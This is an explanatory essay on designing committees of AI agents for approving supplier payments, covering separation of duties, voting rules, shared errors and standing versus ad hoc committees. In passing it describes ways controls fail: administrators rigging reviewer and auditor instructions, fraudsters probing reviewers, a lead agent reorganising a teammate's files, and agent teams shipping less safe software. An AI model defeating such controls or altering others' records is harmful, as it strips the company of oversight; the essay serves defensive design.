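# Committees of AI agents: decision rights, escalation and separation of duties enforced in software

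## What a committee of AI agents is and why duties are separated

A committee of AI agents is a group of two or more agents whose combined decisions determine whether an action goes ahead. The action might be a payment, a change to a live database or an email to a customer. Usually one agent proposes the action, others review it and vote, and it goes ahead only if enough of them approve. The design comes from human institutions, especially banks, where the clerk who requests a payment is never the one who releases it.

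An *agent* here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. It reads the state of a task, picks a tool such as a database query or a bank transfer, reads the result and repeats. A *role* is an agent's job in a process. In practice it consists of written instructions to the model, a set of tools, and credentials (the passwords and keys that open accounts). A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, whereas in computer security the word means the identity to which a system grants permissions.

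A *decision right* is the authority to make binding decisions of a specified kind. For example, an agent has a decision right over a payment if its "no" stops the payment, but not if it can only comment that the invoice looks odd. *Escalation* means passing a case to a higher authority, which may be another agent, another committee or a person. *Separation of duties* is the rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task.

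### An example: the payments committee

Suppose a company lets agents handle its supplier payments. A buyer agent requests payments, and three reviewer agents vote on each request. One checks that the supplier exists and that the bank account belongs to it, one checks the budget, and one checks compliance with the law and company policy. A payer agent holds the bank credentials and pays what the reviewers have approved. An auditor agent reads the audit log, which records proposals, votes, approvals and payments and is stored where none of the agents can alter it.

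The company gets 1,000 requests a month, and 5% of them, or 50, are bad: forged invoices, duplicates, payments to the wrong account. Paying a bad request is a *false acceptance* and costs $20,000. Turning down a good one is a *false refusal* and costs $400.

With no review, the company would lose 50 × $20,000 = $1,000,000 a month. Refusing everything would cost less, 950 × $400 = $380,000, although the cost per refusal would rise above $400 if no supplier got paid for a month. If *p* is the probability that a request is bad, refusing it is cheaper when *p* × $20,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × $400, which means any *p* above 400/20,400, or about 2%. Before review, a request has a 5% chance of being bad, so the payer should refuse it unless the reviewers find enough evidence to bring that chance below 2%.

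### Where the rule comes from

Banks call separation of duties "maker and checker" or "four eyes", where one employee enters a transaction and a second confirms it. Accountants apply the idea more widely, trying to have different people authorise a payment, hold the money, keep the books and reconcile them. Bank supervisors expect something similar. The Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which is still current guidance, describes sound internal controls as essential to running a bank prudently. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, is more specific. According to the summary of its *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*, a sound control programme requires appropriate segregation of duties.

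The military version is stricter. Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) states that the rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in the zone has the *opportunity* to tamper, even if they do not. Even for tamper seals, the people who store and count them may not install them. In Minuteman missile launch centres, the two launch keys go into slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

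In 1973 the computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out that the idea applied to computer systems. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it, under the name "separation of privilege", among eight design principles for protecting information. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Those parties could be programs as well as people and organisations, so their version is the easiest to apply to AI agents.

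In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial and military computing need different kinds of protection, because armies worry mostly about secrets leaking, while companies worry more about fraud and error in their records. They made separation of duty one of the two main defences against fraud and error, with rules that a computer could enforce.

Separation of duties is now a standard item in security catalogues. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a list of safeguards from the US standards agency, includes it as control AC-5. Under this control, an organisation identifies and documents which duties need separating, then defines access permissions to match. NIST adds that the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. It also warns that violations can span several systems, so an organisation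 has to examine them together. In the payments company, a buyer agent might have no vote in the payments software but still be able to edit the database table where that software stores the votes.

### The four steps of a decision

The rule that one party may not do everything leaves open which steps to split. A company could technically satisfy it by letting the buyer agent approve its own requests, as long as another agent made the transfer. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) gave a more exact answer in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, where "agents" are people. They wanted to explain why organisations survive when the people who make the important decisions do not bear most of the resulting gains and losses, as in large corporations, big law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits. They divided a decision into four steps, which map onto the payments committee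 as follows.

| Step | What happens | In the payments committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiation | Someone generates a proposal | The buyer requests a payment |
| Ratification | Someone chooses which proposals go ahead | The three reviewers vote |
| Implementation | Someone carries out the approved proposal | The payer pays |
| Monitoring | Someone measures how the decision makers performed, and rewards them accordingly | The auditor reads the log |

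Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring together "decision control". They argue for giving management and control to different people because those who propose and carry out decisions with other people's money are more likely to stray from the owners' interests. If they also approve their own proposals and grade their own results, no one else checks them. One person may still manage some decisions and control others, provided that nobody has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision.

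Fama and Jensen make an exception for small, simple firms. When only one or two people have the knowledge a decision needs, splitting the steps among more people wastes that knowledge, so such firms usually let the same people manage and control. The owners are still protected because they are more or less the same people as the decision makers, and a proprietor who wastes money wastes their own. AI agents don't have this stake in the company. A buyer agent that requests a payment to a fraudster loses nothing, and the company cannot fix that by giving it shares. On Fama and Jensen's reasoning, agents are an extreme case of the problem that separation is meant to solve.

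The payments committee splits the work more finely than Fama and Jensen require. They let the same person initiate and implement a project, since whoever knows it well enough to propose it is usually the right person to run it. Combining these duties is less useful for payments and riskier, because a buyer agent with the bank credentials could skip the vote. Fama and Jensen cite a similar accounting rule that whoever is responsible for billing should have no part in receiving or recording customers' payments. The auditor is separate from the reviewers so that no agent audits its own vote.

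Fama and Jensen also describe two ways an organisation can delegate a decision. It can split the decision into parts and give each part to a different person, as a management hierarchy does, or it can give the decision to a committee to make jointly, as with a board of directors. The payments company does both, giving the four steps to different agents and one of those steps, ratification, to three reviewers together.

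Fama and Jensen support this theory by observing that very different organisations ended up with much the same devices: hierarchies in which superiors ratify and monitor what subordinates initiate, colleagues who monitor each other, and a board at the top. They take the survival of organisations with these devices as evidence that the devices work. They don't estimate how much fraud or error the separation prevents, and they studied organisations made up of people, not AI agents.

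### What the rule assumes about people

Separation of duties relies on facts about people that a bank doesn't need to write down, the most basic being that they are distinct individuals. A bank can tell that its maker and its checker are two employees, and it cannot duplicate either of them. An operator can copy an agent in seconds by starting the same model with the same instructions under a second account, and software that counts accounts will then count two approvers. NIST's AC-5 control allows functions to be divided among "different individuals or roles". This loose wording does little harm with people, because an employee who holds two roles is still visibly one employee. But an agent's role may be only a page of instructions and a password, so the same model can act as the buyer and, a second later, as the supplier reviewer.

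The rule also needs the second person to exercise independent judgment. The Air Force required each member of a two-person team to know the safety requirements of the task, complete the training, hold a certificate of reliability and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Two people with only interim certification could not form a team. The instruction gives no reason for that ban, but a plausible one is that two people who are not yet fully vetted are a poor check on each other.

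If the company builds all three reviewer agents on the same model, they have the same training and largely the same blind spots, so a forged invoice with a convincing cover story that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the others. Mistakes that several members make on the same cases are *shared errors*, and they can make three votes worth little more than one. Giving the reviewers different roles helps somewhat. The budget reviewer looks at different records from the supplier reviewer, and a forged invoice that fools the supplier reviewer may still exceed the department's remaining budget. But when all three read the same misleading document, their different roles do little to make their readings independent.

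Finally, the rule assumes that people have something to lose by colluding. NIST says that separation of duties reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Two employees who agree to steal can defeat maker and checker. The threat of losing their jobs, reputations or liberty is mostly what stops them. In the Air Force, service members who broke the mandatory provisions violated Article 92 of the military's criminal code. For company boards, Fama and Jensen point to reputation. Most outside directors hold important jobs in other organisations, and their value in the job market falls if the board's control breaks down and a takeover follows. Recruiting a partner is also risky, since the colleague may refuse and report the approach.

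An agent has no career or liberty to lose. The company can shut it down or replace the model, but that mostly hurts the company. A wrongdoer may not need to recruit a partner either, because one owner may control several agents. Anyone who can edit the instructions of the buyer and all three reviewers can get a payment proposed and unanimously approved without persuading anybody. In the payments company, all the agents properly have the same principal, and the danger comes from whoever administers them, who could be a dishonest employee or an intruder with that employee's password. If the agents answer to several firms, one firm might secretly control more than one seat.

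The part of the rule that concerns access does carry over from people to agents. A reviewer agent without bank credentials cannot make a payment, whatever text it produces and whichever model it runs on, even if all three reviewers are copies of one another. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about two keys, and it depends on who holds the keys rather than on the holders' judgment or motives. But the payer will still pay a bad request if the reviewers approve it.

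NIST's advice about audit staff also applies to the people who run the committee. An employee who can edit both the reviewers' instructions and the auditor's can arrange a bad payment and have the auditor ignore it in the log. Separating duties among the agents therefore does little good until the company has separated them among its human administrators.

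## Deciding whether a committee is needed and how long it should last

Separation of duties stops the buyer agent from approving its own requests, but does not specify who or what should approve them. A company can choose between three basic set-ups. It can let one agent do the whole job, let one agent do it subject to a *fixed check*, or let a committee decide. A fixed check is an ordinary program that applies the same rules to every action and blocks those that fail.

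Separation of duties rules out the first. The fixed check is worth trying before anything more elaborate. Suppose 20 of the 50 bad requests each month are exact duplicates or name a bank account that doesn't match the supplier register. A program can catch all 20 with lookups that take milliseconds, and a persuasive cover story can't change the result. That saves 20 × $20,000 = $400,000 a month. It leaves 30 bad requests among 980, about 3%, which is still above the 2% at which refusing becomes cheaper than paying. Those 30 need judgement, because a lookup can't establish whether a consultant worked the forty hours on the invoice.

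Whether one agent or several should make that judgement depends on how much harm an error would do, whether the evidence is split among several holders, how long the work can wait, and the cost of tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge). One agent is enough if errors do little harm and are easy to undo, as in drafting an internal memo, but a bad payment is expensive and hard to reverse. Delay matters little here, since suppliers usually wait weeks for their money and reviewers working in parallel take only as long as the slowest of them. Of the team designs discussed below, the one that used the most tokens used about 103,000 per task. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 1,000 requests a month would cost about $1,030, or a twentieth of one bad payment. The company can therefore afford a committee, but it still needs to know whether one would make better decisions.

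### Whether several agents judge better than one

Teams of agents usually don't outperform a single agent that gets a comparable number of attempts. A team makes many model calls, so comparing it with a single agent that makes only one credits teamwork with gains that come from trying more often. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined the tables of nine published studies. Across 474 comparisons in which the single agent could also sample several answers or had a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not beat the single agent in 74% of cases. Of 123 paired comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt, 53 were no longer wins when the single agent could sample repeatedly. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the 74% is not an estimate for the whole literature.

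*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same model (GPT-4.1, from 2025) and the same tools. One design beat the single agent, by 79.7% to 76.7%, and the other five trailed it by 1.7 to 8.8 points. Part of the reason is that a team can replace a right answer with a wrong one. On school mathematics problems, one design changed the first agent's answer from right to wrong in 36 of 371 cases and from wrong to right in only 6.

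Whether extra agents help depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations at matched compute. Results ranged from an 81% relative gain on financial analysis, which splits neatly into parts, to a 70% loss on step-by-step planning. Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent already got more than about 45% right. A payment reviewer worth deploying should be well above that threshold, although the statistical model behind the threshold explained only about 37% of the variation in results.

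In the test closest to the payments committee's work, *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026), agents checked 300 synthetic credit memos against six written requirements, for example that every mention of the applicant's monthly income agrees. A single agent checked all six requirements in one call. In a team of three agents on the same model, each agent checked two requirements without talking to the others. Liu had planted the defects and could therefore count misses and false alarms separately.

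Working alone, three of the four models missed some of the harder defects, which came with a plausible explanation. On these three models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of those defects. It also raised more false alarms on all four models and used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens. With missed defects and false alarms weighted equally, accuracy changed by two points or less. The agents may have become quicker to object without getting better at telling good work from bad. Liu's analysis is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

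Being quicker to object can still pay. If *p* is the share of items that are bad, the team has the lower expected cost when

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > (extra false-alarm rate ÷ extra share of defects caught) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

If 5% of items are bad, Liu's break-even ratio is between 4 and 15 on the three models where the team caught more. The payments company's ratio is $20,000 ÷ $400 = 50, so three agents would beat one call on those models. But Liu also ran the single agent three times on each memo, which is the fairer comparison. The table applies the measured rates for two of the models to the company's 1,000 monthly requests, before any fixed check. It assumes rates per requirement carry over to whole payment requests.

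| Arrangement | Tokens, relative to one call | Monthly cost of errors, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Monthly cost of errors, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, one call | 1.0 | $179,900 | $6,000 |
| Three agents, two requirements each | 2.2 | $132,500 | $13,900 |
| One agent, three calls, refuse if two object | 3.0 | $158,100 | $3,000 |
| One agent, three calls, refuse if any objects | 3.0 | $82,000 | $400 |

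Asking the same agent three times and refusing if it objects even once is the cheapest arrangement on both models, although Liu treats that comparison as exploratory. Changing the model matters more, because a single call to the stronger model costs a small fraction of what three agents on the weaker one cost. The company should therefore pay for a better reviewer before adding more reviewers.

I would not treat the dollar figures as a forecast, especially those in the Sonnet column, which are based on a handful of errors. Every defect in Liu's memos was a contradiction within the document, but a competent forger's paperwork is internally consistent. Detecting that kind of forgery requires outside evidence, such as a call to the supplier or a record of who signed the contract, which repeated readings of the same invoice can't provide.

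When a review is divided among agents, showing each agent what the others are checking can reduce false alarms. In Liu's study, the Sonnet team raised 15 false alarms, mostly because the agent checking income objected to a housing allowance that fell under another agent's requirement. When each agent could see what the others were checking, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3%.

### When different agents hold different facts

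According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents can help when each holds evidence the others lack, when an outside check can verify their answers, or when they make different mistakes. If every agent reads the same file, discussion can add more thinking about its contents but no new information.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a tradeoff in splitting evidence among agents. A single agent can become less reliable as material builds up in its context, but a team loses information each time one agent summarises for another. Which loss is bigger depends on the task.

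A *hidden profile* is an exercise from social psychology that isolates the second loss. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that all members of the group share some facts, which favour the wrong option, and each also holds private facts. The group can identify the right option only by combining the private facts. In the payments company, all three reviewers might see that an invoice matches a purchase order. Only one knows that the supplier changed its bank details last week, and only one of the others knows that the manager who supposedly signed the order had already left.

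Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents discussed a hiring, investment or property decision and then voted between two options. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models and close to 100% for a single agent with all the facts. The weaker groups scored below the 50% expected from chance because their discussions stayed on the facts all members already had, which favored the wrong option.

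Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a harsher version on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five agents and four options. Debate reached the right answer 18% of the time, while a single agent with all the evidence did so 92.5% of the time, using about a thirtieth of the tokens. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases, so the group often failed before persuasion began because the decisive facts were never shared. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about current ones, but Anthropic describes the same pattern in the literature on human groups, where members either never volunteer facts that only they know or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

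An agent that is allowed to read all the evidence should do so. Evidence should be split only if the law or a contract forbids pooling it, it belongs to different organisations, or there is too much of it for one context. None of these conditions applies to a single company's supplier invoices, so the payments company should give each reviewer the whole file and ask each to concentrate on its own question. An agent can read a bank statement without having the bank password. If some facts must stay with one reviewer, that reviewer should write them into the case file before anyone votes, so that the vote doesn't depend on whether they come up in discussion.

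### Whether roles should be fixed

The roles people impose may not explain why teams of agents rarely judge better. In a second Anthropic experiment, swarms of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, such as programming, art direction and play-testing, and a third named a chief executive who would assign work to the rest. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all three. The choice of model mattered more. In swarms of 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively and got few of them merged, while newer models got most of theirs merged.

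Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, goes further and calls pre-assigned roles an "anti-pattern" that copies human limitations onto agents that lack them. The evidence comes from more than 20,000 task runs across eight models. In one arrangement, a coordinator agent assigned roles and the others worked in parallel. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat the task out. A separate model scored the solutions from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. With 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents that chose their own roles scored 0.875 and the coordinated ones 0.767. The gaps were similar with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

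In this comparison, the agents who chose their roles also saw their predecessors' finished work, and Dochkina attributes the advantage to that information. A more direct test, with eight agents in either free or fixed roles, gave much smaller differences. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while GLM-5, a weaker model, scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. So fixed roles seem to lower a strong model's score by about 0.02 and raise a weaker model's score. The tasks were synthetic, and no human marked the answers.

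This probably doesn't apply to the payments committee, whose roles exist to limit what each agent can do. The judge in Dochkina's experiment read finished solutions, so it would have given a sound payment decision the same mark even if the agent that proposed the payment had also approved it. Separation of duties matters on the rare request where an agent is mistaken or controlled by an intruder, and such cases hardly affect an average quality score. A buyer agent that read the reviewers' work and decided to join them as a fourth reviewer might even raise the average, but it would then have a vote on its own request.

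The finding is relevant to the part of a role that consists of instructions. The company can let a reviewer decide how to investigate an invoice and which records to open, while keeping the reviewer's credentials and vote fixed. Dochkina proposes a similar division for governing such organisations, in which only humans set the mission, humans approve any change to standards and audit, and agents are free to adjust only working details such as batch sizes. The chief's position in Anthropic's game experiment was also set by prompting, so the result is not evidence about a role that software enforces.

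There is some evidence on roles that carry authority, and it is more favourable. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams met business goals better than single agents but ethical standards worse. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, a manager agent and eight coders built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, with safety and cost targets that could not both be met. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. The coders kept to their own modules and were less likely than a single agent to test the whole system, discover that it missed patients, or repair it when they did. Across the models, these three behaviours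 accounted for 84% of the gap.

Having the coders review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change any file, and giving everyone a written safety specification. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was smaller and the explanation fitted less well. All the models were Anthropic's.

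The three reviewers on the payments committee each check only part of a payment, so each can assume that another has considered the whole. The company should tell each reviewer to vote on whether the payment should be made, not just on whether a detail such as the budget line is correct. It should not give any reviewer the power to change another agent's work, because that reviewer could then undo the separation of duties.

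The main reason to have a payments committee is therefore to keep any single agent from deciding alone what the company pays. One strong reviewer that reads everything may judge invoices as well as three would, but anyone who deceives or takes over that reviewer controls the payments.

### Standing and ad hoc committees

A *standing committee* persists across cases, with lasting members, records and rules. An *ad hoc committee* forms for one case and dissolves afterwards. They differ at each step of a committee's life. (A *quorum* is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to count.)

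| Step | Standing committee | Ad hoc committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who convenes it | Nobody; cases arrive automatically | Someone who decides that this case needs one |
| Who appoints the members | An authority, before the cases are known | Often the convener, who knows the case |
| Quorum | Fixed in the rules | Fixed in advance, or else open to the convener |
| Memory | Precedents, records and members' own notes | What the convener hands over |
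| When it dissolves | On a set date, or never | When the case closes |

The main advantage of a standing committee is memory. If a supplier has a good reason to bill twice a month, the committee needs to work that out only once. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) describes a way to give agents this continuity, built on Claude Code, a coding agent whose teammates disappear when the session that started them ends. Each agent therefore keeps a folder with its role, current work, decisions and outstanding commitments, and a lead agent keeps the list of members. After an interruption, one command starts new agents that read their predecessors' folders. The user confirms the initial members, and the lead can later add, rest or retire them. A retired member's folder stays on record.

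Wang's design shows that a standing team can be built, but not that it decides well, because Wang reports no benchmarks. The design counts an agent as present only if it has answered a message in the current session, because lead agents kept writing to teammates that no longer existed. This rule matters for any quorum, since an agent on the membership list may not be there to vote. Another rule, that agents never edit one another's folders, had to be tightened after a "helpful" lead reorganised a teammate's files. In a payments committee, an edit like that would change what another member remembers.

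An agent's memory also becomes less reliable with use. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran agents with ten different memory systems through 50 to 200 sessions and found that accuracy generally fell. Summaries dropped details, and agents used similar entries instead of the right one or answered with values that had since changed. Replacing the model that maintained the memory could also lose facts, although systems that retrieved stored records were nearly unaffected. Agents often kept answering fluently after losing the fact they needed. A standing reviewer with such a memory could approve a payment in June to an account that the supplier had closed in March.

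Standards can change over time, as facts can. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews, although the code changes had not become smaller and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The rise doesn't prove that the reviewers became careless, because they may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. An agent that reads its own past approvals might come to rely on them in much the same way, but one that starts each case afresh can't.

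Another risk is capture, where an outsider or an insider gains lasting influence over the members. A fraudster who faces the same three reviewers every month can send small invoices to learn which wording gets approved, and build a record of approvals before sending a large one. An administrator who plants one false precedent affects every later case that relies on it.

An ad hoc committee avoids most of this by starting fresh, and it can suit the case. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) regroups agents for every question. Agents with the same answer form a cluster, the most confident one speaks for it, and the system cuts the exchanges it predicts to be useless. On one model, this halved the delay compared with a full debate. For a payments decision, though, confidence is a poor reason to give an agent a say, because an agent fooled by a good forgery may be very confident.

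The weakness of an ad hoc committee is that its convener can influence the outcome. Suppose a company has nine reviewers, three of whom are lenient towards a certain kind of invoice, and committees of three decide by majority. A convener who picks the members can choose the three lenient ones every time. If software draws the members at random, 19 of the 84 possible committees have a lenient majority, a chance of about 23%. But a convener who can dissolve the committee and draw again will get a lenient majority after four or five draws on average, so the first draw has to be final and recorded in the audit log.

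*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system that mixes the two forms. Nine agents run machine-learning experiments for long periods. They start without teams, discuss which directions look promising, and form a team around each. The last agent to speak in the discussion writes the list of teams, and the others adopt it. When a team stops making progress, for instance after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or create teams if the affected teams agree. The teams are temporary, but the agents persist, along with a shared log of every experiment and a register of dead ends.

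The system reached an average leaderboard percentile of 74.4 on 24 biomedical tasks, compared with 66.1 for a single-agent system with the same model and computing budget. This is one of the better results for teams, and it comes from work that splits into parallel experiments and has an outside measure of success. Letting the last speaker write the list does little harm here because the scores show when a badly chosen team produces poor experiments, whereas a company may not learn for months that a badly chosen payments committee approved a fraudulent payment.

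### The form for the payments committee

The company should use a standing committee whose members start each case afresh. With 1,000 requests a month, ad hoc committees would give a convener 1,000 chances to choose the members, and most requests are too alike to need a specially chosen committee.

The payments software convenes the committee by sending it every request that passes the fixed check, so the buyer cannot control whether or when the reviewers see a case. The finance director, a person, appoints the three reviewers and approves the model and instructions for each. All three must return a verdict on the current request before the decision counts. If one fails to answer, the request waits.

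Reviewers keep no private notes. For each request, they read the case file, the current supplier register and a short file of precedents that they cannot edit. Only an employee can add a precedent, and each one has a reason and an expiry date. Reviewers may learn less from experience this way, but people can inspect and correct the reviewers' memory.

The committee's mandate lapses after six months unless the finance director reviews a sample of its decisions and then renews it. Replacing a reviewer's model ends that reviewer's appointment early, because the new model may judge differently even under the same instructions. Neither rule stops a patient fraudster from studying three reviewers who judge every case. The company's protection against that depends on how differently the three judge.

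## Choosing the members and the number of votes required

Differences in the three reviewers' judgment matter for ordinary mistakes as well as for fraud. They also affect how many approvals the company should require, because the best number can depend on whether the reviewers err independently or tend to make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for deciding by vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes its setting, in which a group chooses between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that voters are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under those assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the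 chance of a wrong decision approaches zero as the group grows.

Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is right when all three are (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6%. A majority of nine is right 98% of the time. The effect reverses with reviewers who are wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

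Two reviewers are independent if the forged invoices that fool one are no more likely than other forged invoices to fool the other. Independent reviewers can still agree often, since two good reviewers will both approve nearly every honest invoice. The theorem also assumes that members vote for what they believe is right, which may not hold when they answer to different organisations.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between independence and competence. On the payments committee, for example, giving every reviewer a strong model and the whole case file makes each one more competent, but it also makes their remaining mistakes more likely to coincide.

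### Effective votes

One way to express the damage from shared errors is to work out how many independent voters a committee is worth. Score each member 1 on the cases it gets wrong and 0 on the cases it gets right. The correlation between two members' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. For *n* members whose errors have an average correlation of *r* across all pairs,

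effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people interviewed in the same place tend to give similar answers. The average of *n* independent scores has 1/*n* of the variance of a single score. A correlation of *r* between the scores multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. The number of effective votes is the number of independent scores whose average has the same variance as the average of the correlated scores.

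*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model was counted as wrong if it differed from their majority. The average correlation (*r*) between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 votes. More judges like these would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, here about 2.6.

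The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Excluding one method that was unstable across datasets, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual result and the result expected from independent judges.

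Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The task explains part of this, because people disagree about many of the pairs and a "wrong" answer may only be a minority opinion. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli still found only 2.67 effective votes.

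Larger and newer panels give similar figures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same kinds of task. The figure can be lower in finance. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, followed daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In calm markets, when all three made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time. The three were worth 1.03 effective votes, because models that nearly always give the same answer are right or wrong together.

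A committee can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's lower score to these shared errors. Unequal ability probably contributed too, since the weakest model scored 57.7% and its vote counted as much as the best model's.

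A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check labels for e-commerce data. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any one of them. Whether a committee beats its best member depends on how much better that member is than the others and how correlated the members' errors are. The company therefore has to compare any proposed committee with its best reviewer working alone.

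A change in membership can also improve accuracy without much changing the number of effective votes, because that measure averages over all cases, including those where one vote makes no difference. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. The number of effective votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. Replacing one vote can't overturn a majority of 5–2 or larger, so the whole gain came from the 16% of cases that had split 4–3, where accuracy rose by 11 points.

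The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, versus 82.4% for the panel of models. The tests had an advantage because Shu counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests from which these were taken. Still, the result is another reason to get outside evidence, such as a call to the supplier, before adding a fourth agent that reads the same file.

### How many approvals to require

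Counting effective votes does not distinguish between types of error, but paying a forged invoice costs the company fifty times as much as rejecting a good one. The voting rule determines which of these errors the committee makes more often. Under a *k-of-n rule*, a proposal passes if at least *k* of the *n* members approve it. The strictest such rule requires unanimity, and the most permissive requires only one approval.

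The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed this choice in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* for organisations that screen projects. Requiring more approvals reduces false acceptances but increases false refusals. Suppose each payments reviewer approves 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones, and the reviewers' errors are independent. The committee would then have the following error rates:

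| Approvals required, out of three | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Two | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Choosing among these rows requires one more number, which combines how common bad requests are with how much each error costs. Sah and Stiglitz call it β and later work calls it κ. These are the *cost-weighted odds* that a request is bad:

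κ = (share of bad requests × cost of a false acceptance) ÷ (share of good requests × cost of a false refusal).

For the payments company, κ = (0.05 × $20,000) ÷ (0.95 × $400) = 1,000 ÷ 380 = 2.63. If κ were 1, approving everything would cost the same as refusing everything.

Majority voting is the best rule if κ is 1 and members are as likely to approve a bad project as to refuse a good one. If κ is above 1 and members are more likely to approve bad projects than to refuse good ones, the best rule is a majority or stricter. Both of these conditions hold for the payments reviewers, who approve 20% of bad requests and refuse 10% of good ones.

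Sah and Stiglitz also show that the required number of approvals should rise as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. If members make both kinds of error at the same rate, the best rule needs about one more approval for every two extra members. Adding two reviewers and keeping the old threshold therefore makes a committee more permissive. If a company requires unanimity however large the committee gets, the committee will eventually refuse most good requests.

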